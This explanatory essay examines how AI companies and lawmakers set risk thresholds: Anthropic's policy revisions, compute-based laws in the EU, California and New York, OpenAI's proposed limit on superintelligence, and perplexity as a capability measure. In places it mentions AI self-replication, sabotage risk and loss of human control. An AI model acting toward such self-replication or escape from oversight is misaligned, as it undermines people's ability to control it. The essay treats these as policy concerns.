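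In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold it then used, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's best tests made of research tasks had saturated by the summer. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic still thought its models had not met its threshold of a doubled pace, but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

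Harder tests help for a while, but they take longer to build and grade, and a model may be able to pass them before they are finished. Anthropic can instead rely on the trend in its combined score or on what its staff observe, but outsiders would find both harder to check than a list of failed tasks.

### Rules that change as models approach them

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023, when it released the first version, and July 2026. It has published its reasons, some of which are persuasive. The first version treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that required only more testing. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a temporary measure while it worked out what the threats were. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance,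 because the most accurate ones changed too often.

Other changes look worse because of their timing. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its rules so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that security. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that only a few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made it a year earlier.

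The old threshold for AI research had a lower level, AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic found this level increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and version 3.4 has no threshold at that level, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so it did not simply drop the precautions.

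The largest change that February was to Anthropic's promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

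Every company can make this argument about its rivals, which makes it hard to refute and dangerous to accept. Anthropic has tried to limit when it applies by promising to match competitors that have strong safety measures, and to delay if it is clearly ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and said it would handle that risk through its rules for users and for model behavior.

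Anthropic's July 2026 revision addressed an ambiguity in the threshold. AI might make research much faster than it would otherwise be, while overall progress stays at its old pace because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. The new wording is clearer, but it means that the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do research without ever meeting the threshold.

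### What the law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws mostly require companies to have thresholds but let the companies choose them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed its safety chapter. They must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable risk levels based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain what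 safeguards each level requires.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows the California law, takes effect in January 2027.

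Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for ability because it is much easier to measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. A model cannot lower it by doing badly on a test. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

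which puts it over the EU's line before anyone knows what it can do.

However, models trained at a fixed compute limit become more capable each year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in a little over two years a developer can match a model at California's limit with a tenth of the computing. The new model would be at the EU's limit, but California's law would not cover it unless its developer had also trained a model above California's limit. Regulators can also learn little from training compute about how much a model gains from extra computing when people use it.

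Anthropic (2026) proposes a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with either $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research. It acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The revenue and spending test spares small developers the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small group that copied a dangerous model cheaply.

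### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on a limit to how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. Companies would loosen the limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

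Most company thresholds concern a particular danger, such as biological weapons. The limit on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman propose would apply even to an AI with good intentions and no known harmful skill. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

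Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to one that did not. Altman and Brockman's only criterion for the first limit is whether people can still monitor the models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the writer Stephen Downes (2026) goes further, calling the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

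OpenAI responds to the first complaint by saying that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, which one company could hardly do by itself. It also says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Downes still has a point, because a limit that the people proposing it expect to loosen could rise as fast as the models improve. Whether it restrains anyone depends on who decides that safety methods have improved enough to loosen it.

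### Perplexity as a measure of ability

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A model that gives half of the correct words a probability of one half and the rest a probability of one eighth also has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

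OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity, which Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent. These gains multiply over a passage, so the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the unnamed model makes the right sequence of 100 tokens about three million times as probable.

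Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his view, most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from simply training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting the next line of a proof, a contract or a quarrel requires some knowledge of mathematics, law or people. Perplexity therefore reflects knowledge of nearly every subject at once, and it doesn't saturate as a list of tasks does. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone, while doubting that it was exactly the right measure.

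Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but raises two problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI measures perplexity after the first stage of training, so the score leaves out everything a model learns later, including how to reason at length. GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, yet it matched or beat professionals in most of OpenAI's comparisons of office work. A company that reached a perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable by spending more on later training.

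Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total of 80 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would also have to test on the same text and make sure that no model had trained on it. Mowshowitz replies that comparing each company's new models with its own earlier ones would be useful enough to start with. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure even of that, and worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it.

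An average over all text can also hide a rare but dangerous skill. Suppose that specialist knowledge of pathogens matters for one token in 100,000, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. This large improvement would lower the logarithm of perplexity by only 0.000045, less than 1/3,000 of the difference between GPT-4 and the unnamed model. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measures, and for biology or hacking, a threshold would have to rely almost entirely on those other measures.

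Perplexity is least suited to measuring the gap between AI and people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do, although those models could do almost nothing that a person is paid for. A perplexity score can therefore be used to compare one model with another, but it is little help in comparing either with people.

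Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring intelligence on a scale at all. He compares intelligence scores with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond, the next step up, is about four times as hard as corundum. Perplexity is a real quantity, but equal drops in it need not bring equal gains in ability, so a rule that allowed a fixed drop each year might permit a small change one year and an upheaval the next.

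Yudkowsky similarly complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit could still work if companies approached it in small steps, stopped after each to test for dangerous abilities, and published what they found. Cotra, who welcomed OpenAI's figures, hopes other companies will publish theirs. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to do so. He says Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities but has not named a measure of its own that the industry could share.
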